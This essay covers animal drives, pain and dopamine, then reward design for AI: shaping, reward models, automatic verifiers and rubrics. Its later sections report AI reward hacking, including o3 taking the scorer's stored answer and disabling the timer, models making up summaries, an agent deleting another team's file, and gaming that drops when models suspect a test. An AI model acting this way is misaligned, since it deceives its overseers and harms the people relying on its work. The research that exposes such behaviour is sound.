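The last property is an aversion to risk, which does not fit the juncos' behaviour. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal with a single need has a drive equal to the square of its shortfall. A bird that lacks 10 seeds and eats four for certain is left with a drive of 6² = 36. If it gambles on one seed or seven, its drive will be 81 or 9, which averages 45. For a bird that lacks 20 seeds, the figures are 256 and 265. The gamble leaves the average drive 9 higher at any level of hunger, so the model cannot reproduce the juncos' switch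 to the variable station at 1°C. A bird that will starve before morning gains nothing by ending the day slightly closer to its setpoint, but its drive in the model still falls.

### Why the result depends on discounting

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if the discount factor γ is below 1, a policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards also minimises the discounted sum of drives, and vice versa. An animal that only pursues reward therefore also keeps its body as stable as it can. The proof takes a few lines. Let *D*₀ be the drive at the start and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on the drives after each step. The return is

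*G* = (*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, multiplied by a further γ, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

*G* = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The animal cannot change *D*₀, so it can increase the return only by reducing the discounted sum of drives in the second bracket.

If γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and that sum drops out. The return is then *D*₀ for every path that ends at the setpoints, however bad the path. The animal that lacks 6 units of food and 8 of water shows this:

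| Path | Drive at each stage | Rewards | Return if γ = 0.9 | Return if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, then eat | 10, 6, 0 | 4, 6 | 9.4 | 10 |
| Eat, then drink | 10, 8, 0 | 2, 8 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Nearly die, then recover | 10, 50, 0 | −40, 50 | 5 | 10 |

Without discounting, the animal is like a walker who earns a point for every metre descended and loses one for every metre climbed. Every route between the same two places gives the same score, even one over a mountain.

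Keramati and Gutkin think this explains why animals discount the future, but the explanation holds only if brains compute reward as a change in drive. If an animal instead received a punishment at every step equal to its current drive, the three paths would score −6, −8 and −50 without discounting, and the animal would still choose the first. The theorem does show that the drive-reduction reward is safe for an animal that discounts for some other reason, such as the chance that a hawk will catch it before its next meal.

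### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals sometimes act before they lack anything. In an experiment published in 1980, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the rats' temperature fell significantly. Over eight days this fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

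When the signal comes, the rat's temperature is still normal, so there is no drive to reduce. But a rat that warms up early will stay closer to its setpoint over the following hours than one that waits. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could respond to the signal or do nothing, and it learned to respond because later deviations from the setpoint counted as punishment. Other theories treat such preparations as reflexes, but the homeostatic model predicts that animals could also learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal precedes cold.

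Explaining the milk experiment requires another assumption, because the brain has to assign a reward long before the stomach has digested a meal. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the effect of food from taste and smell. Milk that enters the stomach through a tube has no taste, so the estimate is zero and the rat does not learn to run for it. Saccharin tastes like sugar but has no calories, so the brain overestimates its effect and animals work for it.

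In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to work for water only if they could taste it, but they stopped once enough had reached the body, whether or not they had tasted it. The animals first learned to press a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. Only the first group learned to press the yellow key. But when animals received different proportions of their water by the two routes, they stopped pressing after the same total amount.

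An error in the estimate can also lead to overeating. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus *T* to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of what the body needs. If the drive is the square of the shortfall and each bite supplies *K* units of energy, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by *T*/(2*K*). With a bonus of 12 and bites of 2 units, the animal behaves as if its setpoint were 3 units higher, and it may gain weight. The bonus describes overeating well but explains little, because the theorist can choose whatever value fits the animal's intake.

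### Neurons for hunger and thirst

Since 2015 neuroscientists have been able to test drive reduction by switching hunger on and off. AgRP neurons, named after a protein they make, are cells deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus, that become active when the body is short of energy. If researchers add a gene that makes these cells sensitive to light and then shine light on them through a thin fibre, a well-fed mouse eats voraciously. Mice without working AgRP neurons stop eating.

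Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested whether the activity of AgRP neurons is unpleasant. They gave well-fed mice two flavours of calorie-free gel and activated the neurons while the mice ate one flavour. The mice came to like that flavour less. Hungry mice came to prefer a flavour they had eaten while the neurons were silenced. Mice also avoided places where light switched the neurons on. Hull would have predicted these results if the activity of AgRP neurons is the hunger drive.

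Recordings of the neurons in awake mice were harder to reconcile with Hull. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) used a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active. They fasted mice overnight and then put a pellet in the cage. The signal fell by 37%, and on average 96% of the fall came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. Peanut butter that the mice could see and smell but not reach also lowered the signal. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (2024) reports that activity rose within seconds when mice could expect to lose access to food.

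So the neurons respond to the prospect of food as well as to the state of the body. This is a problem for the simple drive-reduction theory. If the neurons' activity is the drive, seeing a pellet already gives the mouse nearly all the reward it can get, so it should have no reason to eat the pellet.

The same laboratory investigated this in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016). They used light to activate the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, and offered food only after switching the light off. The mice ate almost as much as after a night without food. One minute of activation raised the amount they ate in the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a half-hour gap between the light and the food made only a modest difference. Hunger therefore leaves some change elsewhere in the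 brain that lasts after the AgRP neurons are no longer active.

The 2016 study also found that activating the neurons before a meal made mice prefer the flavour they ate afterwards, the opposite of Betley's result. The timing may explain the difference. In Betley's experiment the neurons stayed active while the mice ate, so the flavour accompanied hunger that did not go away. In the 2016 study the mice tasted the flavour after the hunger had ended.

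Experiments with levers are harder to reconcile with Hull's theory. If hunger is unpleasant, mice should work to turn the neurons off, but in both laboratories they did not. Chen and colleagues found that mice would press a lever to turn the neurons on, provided that food had been available during training. Mice trained without food hardly pressed at all. So the neurons' activity was not rewarding in itself, but the mice had learned that it made eating better.

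*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely mechanism. Activating AgRP neurons did not produce a sustained release of dopamine by itself, but it increased the amount released when the mouse met familiar food and reduced the amount released in response to cocaine. Suppressing the dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived made the mice eat less over the next half hour, while suppressing them between the tenth and fifteenth minutes had no effect. Bacharach and colleagues conclude that hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating much more rewarding, which would account for both the avoidance and the lever-pressing.

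Thirst fits Hull's theory better. In *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* (2017), Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues kept thirst neurons active for hours and gave mice a lever that paused the stimulation. The mice pressed it far more than a lever that did nothing. Chen and colleagues found that mice drank intensely while their thirst neurons were being stimulated, but drank no more than usual when the neurons were stimulated for an hour and the stimulation stopped before water was offered.

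Keramati and Gutkin's model explains hunger better than Hull's because it measures drive by what the body lacks. Seeing a pellet changes the activity of AgRP neurons but not the body's shortage of energy, so eating the pellet is still rewarding, and the reward is larger when the shortage is greater. The model can explain why well-fed mice eat voraciously when these neurons are artificially activated only if the brain can misjudge what the body lacks, as it misjudges saccharin. Consistent with this, *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025) reports that activating the neurons made well-fed mice drink saccharin.

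### Pain

An animal can learn from hunger because it becomes hungry slowly and can recover. Other dangers are too sudden for this. No animal can learn by experience that heating up beyond about 45°C is bad, because its body does not recover. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their setpoint and could move one unit at a time. None strayed more than 61 units away, because each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment. An animal can learn this way only if harm comes in small steps and the fatal limit is further out than the animal strays while learning.

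Pain warns of harm while the harm is still small, and a few people are born unable to feel it. One was a boy in northern Pakistan who put knives through his arms and walked on hot coals as street theatre. He died in his early teens after jumping off a roof. His case prompted the geneticist James Cox and colleagues to study the condition, and in 2006 they described six other people with it, from three families in the same region. The six could feel touch, warmth and pressure, but none had ever felt pain. All had injured their lips or tongue by biting them as small children, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or had bone infections, which their families noticed only because of a limp or an unused limb. The researchers traced the condition to a single gene, which pain-sensing nerve cells need to send signals.

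People who cannot feel pain can still understand that fire burns and knives cut. This knowledge does not replace pain, partly because pain prompts many adjustments that are too frequent and minor for anyone to think about. For example, someone who stands for a long time shifts their weight whenever a joint begins to ache. Psychologists in Montreal studied a student, known as Miss C., who felt no pain and did not make these adjustments. Her joints became inflamed, and she died of infections at 29.

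In a 2019 review, *Pain: A Precision Signal for Reinforcement Learning and Control*, the neuroscientist Ben Seymour argued that pain is a signal the brain adjusts to guide behaviour. Animals learn from it which sights and actions lead to harm. It also controls what they do at the time, making an animal pull its foot away now and rest the injured leg for the next week. Pain is a poor measure of damage, though it is often treated as one. A paper cut can be very painful, and soldiers may hardly notice severe wounds. An animal running from a predator has more urgent things to do than protect its leg, so it makes sense for its pain to weaken until it is safe.

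In a 2018 experiment, Seymour and colleagues gave volunteers continuous pain and let them learn how to end it. The pain felt weaker while they still had something to learn about getting relief. If pain only measured damage, it would not have changed in this way. Attention to a difficult task can also reduce pain, so the result is not conclusive evidence for Seymour's account, but the reduction followed the course of learning as his model predicted.

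One can describe relief from pain as a fall in drive, as with thirst, though the setpoints differ. The body can have too much or too little water, and an animal stops drinking when it has had enough, but no amount of injury is too little. Pain also responds to threats, such as a hot surface, before there is a deficit to correct.

### Prediction errors and dopamine

A drive or a pain can reward or punish only what is happening now, but animals learn about events that come long before the food or the injury. In reinforcement learning, an agent does this with the temporal-difference prediction error, written δ (delta). After each step, the agent compares what it expected with the reward it received plus what it now expects:

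δ = *r* + γ*V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

*V* is the value function, the agent's estimate of the return to come. Take the artificial junco that flies for two steps to reach seven seeds, with γ = 0.9. Suppose it has learned a value of 6 for the point halfway, but still gives the start of the flight a value of only 3. It sets off, gets no reward, and reaches the halfway point:

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4

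The flight is going better than the animal expected. It adds a fraction of the error, say a tenth, to the old value, so the value of the start rises from 3 to 3.24. After many flights the values settle at 5.67 for the start and 6.3 for the halfway point, and the error is 0.9 × 6.3 − 5.67 = 0. The animal then learns nothing new from a successful flight. If it arrives expecting a return of 7 and finds the dish empty, the error is −7.

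In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal prediction errors much like the junco's. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons fired faster when a reward, or a signal that predicted one, came as a surprise (a positive error). They did not react to a reward that the monkey fully expected (zero error), and they slowed down when an expected reward failed to come (a negative error).

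Neurons' activity can match a formula without causing learning. Better evidence that dopamine neurons cause learning comes from blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats. Once a rat has learned that one signal predicts an outcome, it learns nothing about a second signal that always appears with the first, because the outcome is no longer a surprise. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the second signal, as they would have after a real prediction error.

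The temporal-difference formula also seems to describe learning about pain. In 2004 Seymour and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them pairs of pictures that predicted strong or weak pain in the hand. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, followed the temporal-difference error as the second picture confirmed or reversed the prediction from the first.

The formula does not specify where *r* comes from, but a drive can supply it. If *r* is the fall in drive, the same pellet should cause a larger error in a hungry animal than in a full one. This fits Bacharach's finding that silencing AgRP neurons in food-deprived mice greatly reduced their dopamine response to food. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the homeostatic model to dopamine responses that change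 with an animal's need for salt.

But the dopamine system carries more than one signal. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine neurons that differ in the genes they express, the regions they connect to and their activity, and many do not signal reward prediction errors. Even in the pathway where such errors are clearest, dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, although the error should be zero under the simple formula. A defender of the formula can explain this by assuming that value rises more and more steeply near the goal, but an experiment would then have to measure that curve separately.

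In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) taught rats that one neutral signal followed another, with no reward involved, and only later paired signals with a reward. Dopamine release matched prediction errors at both stages. If a reward is a fall in drive, the first stage had no reward, so there was no reward prediction error for dopamine to signal. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) reports that dopamine also reflects how intense a stimulus is, more so in some brain regions than in others. Hamidi and Deacon cite similar evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about particular features. Reward prediction error remains a good description of many dopamine neurons, but dopamine as a whole seems to help animals learn what will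 happen as well as how good it will be.

### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge's experiments suggest that wanting something and liking it depend on partly different brain systems, and that dopamine, often called the brain's pleasure chemical, matters more for wanting than for liking. Rats lick their lips when something sweet touches the tongue and gape at something bitter. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop eating and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips at sugar, so they seem to like it without wanting it. Liking depends more on opioids, which the brain makes itself. People who take drugs that block opioids rate tasty food as less pleasant.

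According to Berridge's theory of incentive salience, how much an animal wants something depends on the combination of what it has learned and its current bodily state. In a 2013 experiment, he and Mike Robinson taught rats that when a lever appeared, extremely salty water would be squirted into their mouths. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although the salty water had always tasted disgusting to them.

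An agent that learned only from temporal-difference errors could not do this. It would have stored a negative value for the lever, which would rise only after the agent tasted the salt again and enjoyed it. So what an animal wants can change as soon as its bodily state does. Keramati and Gutkin's model can account for this if the animal remembers that the lever signals salt and recalculates the current value of salt.

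Keramati and Gutkin object that incentive salience cannot explain why the rats raised their body temperature before receiving alcohol. In that theory, bodily state amplifies wanting when the signal appears, but the rats' temperature was still normal then. The objection shows that the theory is incomplete, but it does not affect the separation between wanting and liking, which has independent support.

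### Drives as a utility function

A utility function ranks outcomes, and a drive ranks conditions of the body, with those closer to the setpoints ranked higher. But if the outcomes are things like food and water, their ranking changes as the animal eats and drinks. For example, the animal that lacks 6 units of food and 8 of water has a drive of 10. If it can have 6 units of either, it drinks, because the water would lower its drive to 6.3 and the food only to 8. If it then gets the same choice again, it prefers the food, which would lower its drive to 2, while more water would raise it to 7.2.

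A single function, −*D*, can explain both choices if an observer records the animal's bodily condition as well as what it chose. From the choices alone, the observer would think that the animal had changed its mind. An experimenter can also measure how much water the animal lacks and use that to predict the switch.

The prediction depends on knowing the setpoints, which can change. Fever raises the setpoint for temperature, so a patient at 38°C may shiver and ask for a blanket. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a setpoint that shifts with experience could also help explain drug addiction. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people acquire setpoints for wealth, health or moral worth, and try to keep them in balance. This is plausible for someone saving towards a fixed sum, but nobody can measure a setpoint for moral worth separately from behaviour. If researchers can adjust the setpoints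 to fit any choice, the theory no longer predicts choices.

The function −*D* also leaves out much of what animals want. A parent may starve while feeding its young, and rats explore new places when they lack nothing. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards that affect a regulated bodily variable, which excludes company and novelty. Hamidi and Deacon object instead that many bodily variables have lethal limits, so staying within bounds matters more than getting as close as possible to an ideal. The junco that gambles on a freezing evening is an example.

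Drives also train behaviour, which a utility function in the choice-based sense does not do. Behaviour that an animal learned while hungry can outlast the hunger. A rat that has pressed a lever for food until pressing became a habit will keep pressing for a while after it is full, even though another pellet has no value according to its current drive.

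## How do designers turn a goal into a reward?

Unlike an animal, a robot inherits no drives, so its designer has to write a reward function. Suppose the robot should fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a square on the other side. The simplest reward function gives 1 when the robot reaches the square and 0 at every other step. This states the task correctly, but a robot that begins by acting at random may take a very long time to reach the square. Until it does, every policy it tries gets the same reward, 0.

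A reward function therefore defines the task, and it can also leave "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two roles. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how much the bread crumbs matter in a simulated version of the key-and-door task. Agents rewarded only for reaching the square learned the task in 11 of 20 training runs. When they were also rewarded for seeing new views, picking up the key and opening the door, they learned it in all 20.

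Stating the task can be hard too, because the designer has to assign a number to everything the reward function mentions. Abel and colleagues cite the difficulty of deciding how many points a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. If the robot earns 1 point for washing a plate and loses 3 for a scuff, it gains points by scuffing the wall whenever this saves enough time to wash four more plates. The designer may never have intended that trade-off. For some goals, no choice of numbers gives a correct reward function of the usual kind.

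### Drives and designed rewards

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each room it cleans, and loses 5 points for each collision and one point for each minute its battery is nearly empty. The collision penalty resembles pain. It comes while the damage is still small, so the robot can learn to slow down near furniture before it breaks anything. The battery penalty resembles hunger, since it lasts until the robot recharges. Like drives, these penalties are proxies, because neither directly measures what the designer wants, which is clean rooms and a robot that lasts for years. The designer also has to balance the penalties against the other rewards, because a robot with only the collision penalty would do best by staying still.

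The comparison doesn't hold when something goes wrong. If the robot avoids collisions by cleaning only the middle of each room, the designer can rewrite the reward function and retrain it the same night, whereas an animal's badly adjusted drive changes only over generations. The robot can also learn from mistakes that would kill an animal, because someone can carry it to its charger and let it try again.

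This makes designed rewards easier to correct, but it removes the safeguard of natural selection. A junco whose drives made it circle a tree stump instead of feeding would starve, and any genes responsible would become rarer, but a machine with an equally bad reward function will keep circling until a person notices.

### Hints that pay too well

Machines do end up circling. Suppose a designer puts a marker on the way to a goal and pays the agent 0.2 for entering it, as a hint that it is on the right path. The goal is five steps further on. Reaching it pays 1 and ends the task. But the agent can also step off the marker and back on, which takes two steps and pays another 0.2. If the discount factor is 0.9, an agent standing on the marker can expect these returns:

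- **Going to the goal:** 0.9⁵ × 1 = 0.59
- **Circling forever:** 0.2 × (0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + …) = 0.2 × 0.81/0.19 = 0.85

The agent has learned correctly that circling has the higher return, so it circles. Lowering the extra reward below about 0.14 would give reaching the goal the higher return, but only at this distance. If the goal were ten steps away, it would be worth 0.35, and the extra reward would have to be below about 0.08. The designer would therefore need to know the solution to the problem to choose a safe extra reward.

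In the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball and might learn to keep touching it instead of trying to win.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution, potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

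*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

With this formula, an agent that gains reward by entering a situation loses it by leaving. Suppose the marker has a potential of 0.2 and every other place has a potential of 0. Stepping off the marker now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and stepping back on gives 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18. One lap adds −0.2 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.9² = −0.034 to the return, and endless laps add −0.034/0.19 = −0.18. An agent that walks to the goal also loses 0.18 by leaving the marker, but no further hints affect it after that. Its return is 0.59 − 0.18 = 0.41, compared with −0.18 for circling.

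The same thing happens on any path. Added up from the start, the hints are

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + γ²(γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) + …

The terms pair up as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, but here every potential after the first cancels completely. If the potential is zero where the task ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which the agent cannot change. (In the marker example, the remainder is −0.18 instead of −0.2 because each reward comes at the end of a step.) The hints therefore cannot make a worse policy score higher than a better one. Ng and his colleagues also proved that no other form of hint is certain to be harmless if the designer doesn't know how the environment works.

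A useful potential rises towards the goal. Suppose the potential of each place is 0.9 to the power of its distance from the goal in steps. From five steps away, a step closer adds 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.590 = 0 to the reward, and a step back adds 0.9 × 0.531 − 0.590 = −0.11. The agent therefore gets feedback on a mistake immediately instead of several steps later. This is much like giving it a good first guess at the value function, and Murphy reports a proof that the two are equivalent for agents that store a separate value for every situation. A bad guess doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy slower to find.

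### Rewards from human comparisons

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer to a question. A language model first learns to predict text, and its designers then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers, so they need some way to score them. One method starts by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number *r* that accounts for these choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

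P(people prefer A to B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If they choose it 90% of the time, training widens the gap between the rewards towards 2.2. As with the utilities of a junco, the zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

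The language model then earns reward for answers that the reward model predicts people would choose. Its designers hope these are accurate and helpful. But people may choose a fluent answer that is wrong, and the reward model may misjudge answers unlike any that people compared. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that used a second, "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. When they trained a language model to score higher on the first reward model, its gold score fell beyond a certain point. One remedy is to combine several reward models, which may not all make the same mistakes. Designers also commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts too far from how it wrote before this training.

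### Rewards from automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, designers can often do without a reward model. A program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1-Zero, a model it released in January 2025. For each problem, the method generates a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers then score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

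Designers reward an answer that matches the reference or code that passes the tests. They hope this will produce sound reasoning and code that also works in cases the tests don't cover, but a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number gets the same reward as a good one. Designers can also reward individual steps, but Murphy notes that a reward model for steps is typically harder to learn than one for final results.

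*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately incomplete check. A language model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving an answer of twelve digits, each a 1 or a 2. The checker looked only at the last pair, so an answer with only that pair right earned the same reward as a complete one. A model that guessed would get the last pair right once in four attempts, but all twelve digits only once in 4,096. During training, the model is therefore likely to learn to get just the last pair right long before it finds the complete answer.

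### Rewards from written criteria

Medical advice has no single correct answer to check. Designers can instead write a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric, and have another language model judge whether an answer meets them. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *s*ₖ is 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Suppose the reward for answering a question about chest pain gives a weight of 4 to telling the patient when to call an ambulance, and a weight of 2 to each of three less important points. An answer that leaves out the ambulance advice but includes the rest still earns 6/10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a fault in how the reward adds up the criteria, since meeting easy ones can make up for missing a critical one. Designers can instead group criteria so that an answer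 earns nothing for the group unless it meets all of them.

Designers who use a rubric reward the answers that a judge accepts, and hope that these are good answers overall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how this hope can fail. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models from different companies check the results. They then measured how often all three checkers rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

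The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many, so using a better judge greatly reduces the problem.

A strong judge does not help with what the criteria leave out. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model. When judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something, so adding material raised the score.

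*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at every training step, so that the model never trains on quite the same list twice. RubricArmor instead repairs the rubric before training. Repair seems the better response to a missing criterion, because leaving out other criteria can't add the missing one.

### Reward without the task

Researchers call a reward function misspecified when it doesn't match the task. They use the term reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a system exploits the mismatch to earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

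METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports many cases of cheating by o3, a model OpenAI released that year. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked o3 to write a faster version of a program. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled the timer. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this, and it answered no every time. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of software tasks, but in every run on one of the AI research tasks. METR suggests that cheating was more common on research tasks partly because the model could read the whole scoring function.

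o3 received no reward in these tests. METR takes the cheating as evidence that similar behaviour had been rewarded during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning. In one of its eight tests, the model had to summarise an article from a file that was empty, and the scoring code checked only the summary's format. Some models made up a summary. Across the eight tests, the trained models gamed the task between 32% and 170% more often than their predecessors. The average increase was 301% in coding tests and 43% elsewhere, which is consistent with the heavy use of coding problems in training. Greater ability explains part of the difference, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the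 harder tests to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found that R1-Zero cheated substantially more on identical tasks than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning.

Cheating rates now differ widely between models. In results that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one example of cheating, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

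A low rate of cheating in one test may not carry over to others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it cheated in another. Some models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious loophole, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, benchmarks could make the newest models look more honest than they are in ordinary use.

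### Telling, punishing and repairing

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. This barely worked on o3, which still planned to cheat in most of METR's runs on one task. It has worked better on some later models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems without such an instruction and on 20% with it. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell only from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%). Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that instructions, or permission to give up on a task, substantially reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

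Designers could also penalise cheating whenever a monitor detects it during training, but METR warns that this may teach a model to cheat more subtly. Suppose a model receives 1 for honest success or undetected cheating, −1 for detected cheating and 0 for failure. If the monitor catches 90% of crude cheating and 20% of subtle cheating, crude cheating averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and subtle cheating averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An honest attempt that succeeds half the time averages 0.5. With these invented numbers, the penalty makes crude cheating worse than honest work but leaves subtle cheating better. METR cites an OpenAI finding that such training sometimes led models to cheat in ways that were harder to detect.

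METR prefers to use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them in the scoring function, so that exploiting them no longer raises the score, whether or not the attempt is detected. But designers can close only the loopholes they know about, and METR expects cheating to become harder to recognise as models become more capable.

### Rewards that level off

Many designed rewards have no upper limit. Murphy retells Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that earns reward for every paper clip and turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. A homeostatic reward is given for reducing a drive, so it stops once the need is met. If the machine had a setpoint of 100 paper clips, the 101st would move it away from that setpoint and reduce its reward. Some researchers consider homeostatic rewards safer because they give an agent less reason to do anything extreme.

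Engineers can use Keramati and Gutkin's formula for this without much change. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves a version of their result for agents that act continuously instead of in steps, so maximising reward again amounts to keeping the body stable. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the formula is also related to reward shaping. One can see the connection by splitting the reward for a fall in drive from *D* to *D*′ into two parts:

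*D* − *D*′ = (*D* − γ*D*′) − (1 − γ)*D*′

The first part is a shaping hint with a potential of −*D*, so it guides the agent without changing which policy is best. The second part is a small penalty for whatever drive remains, and it defines the task as staying near the setpoints. With γ = 0.9, a drink that lowers the drive from 10 to 6 gives a reward of 4, with 4.6 from the first part and −0.6 from the second.

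Metoyer used rewards of this kind as hints in the key-and-door task. The agent had three needs, for new views, picking things up and opening doors, and each grew a little at every step. The drive was the sum of their squares, which was 0.75 at the start. Since the agent could not relieve more drive than it began with, the hints could never add more than 0.75 to its return, however often it repeated an action. In one set of runs, all 20 agents given a fixed bonus for each pick-up learned to keep dropping the key and picking it up again, about 297 times per attempt at the task, while none of the 20 agents with homeostatic hints did.

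The limit did not always prevent such behaviour. Under a different training setting, 9 of 20 agents kept dropping and retrieving the key when their needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did so when their needs grew by 1/30. Agents whose needs grew faster, by 1/20 per step, lost reward by doing this because their other two needs went unmet. No agent kept doing it in a second task, where the goal was to reach a ball behind a locked door.

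Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero, something like a drug that removes hunger without food. The number of runs in which the agents learned the key-and-door task fell from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. In the second task, it fell from 20 of 20 to none.

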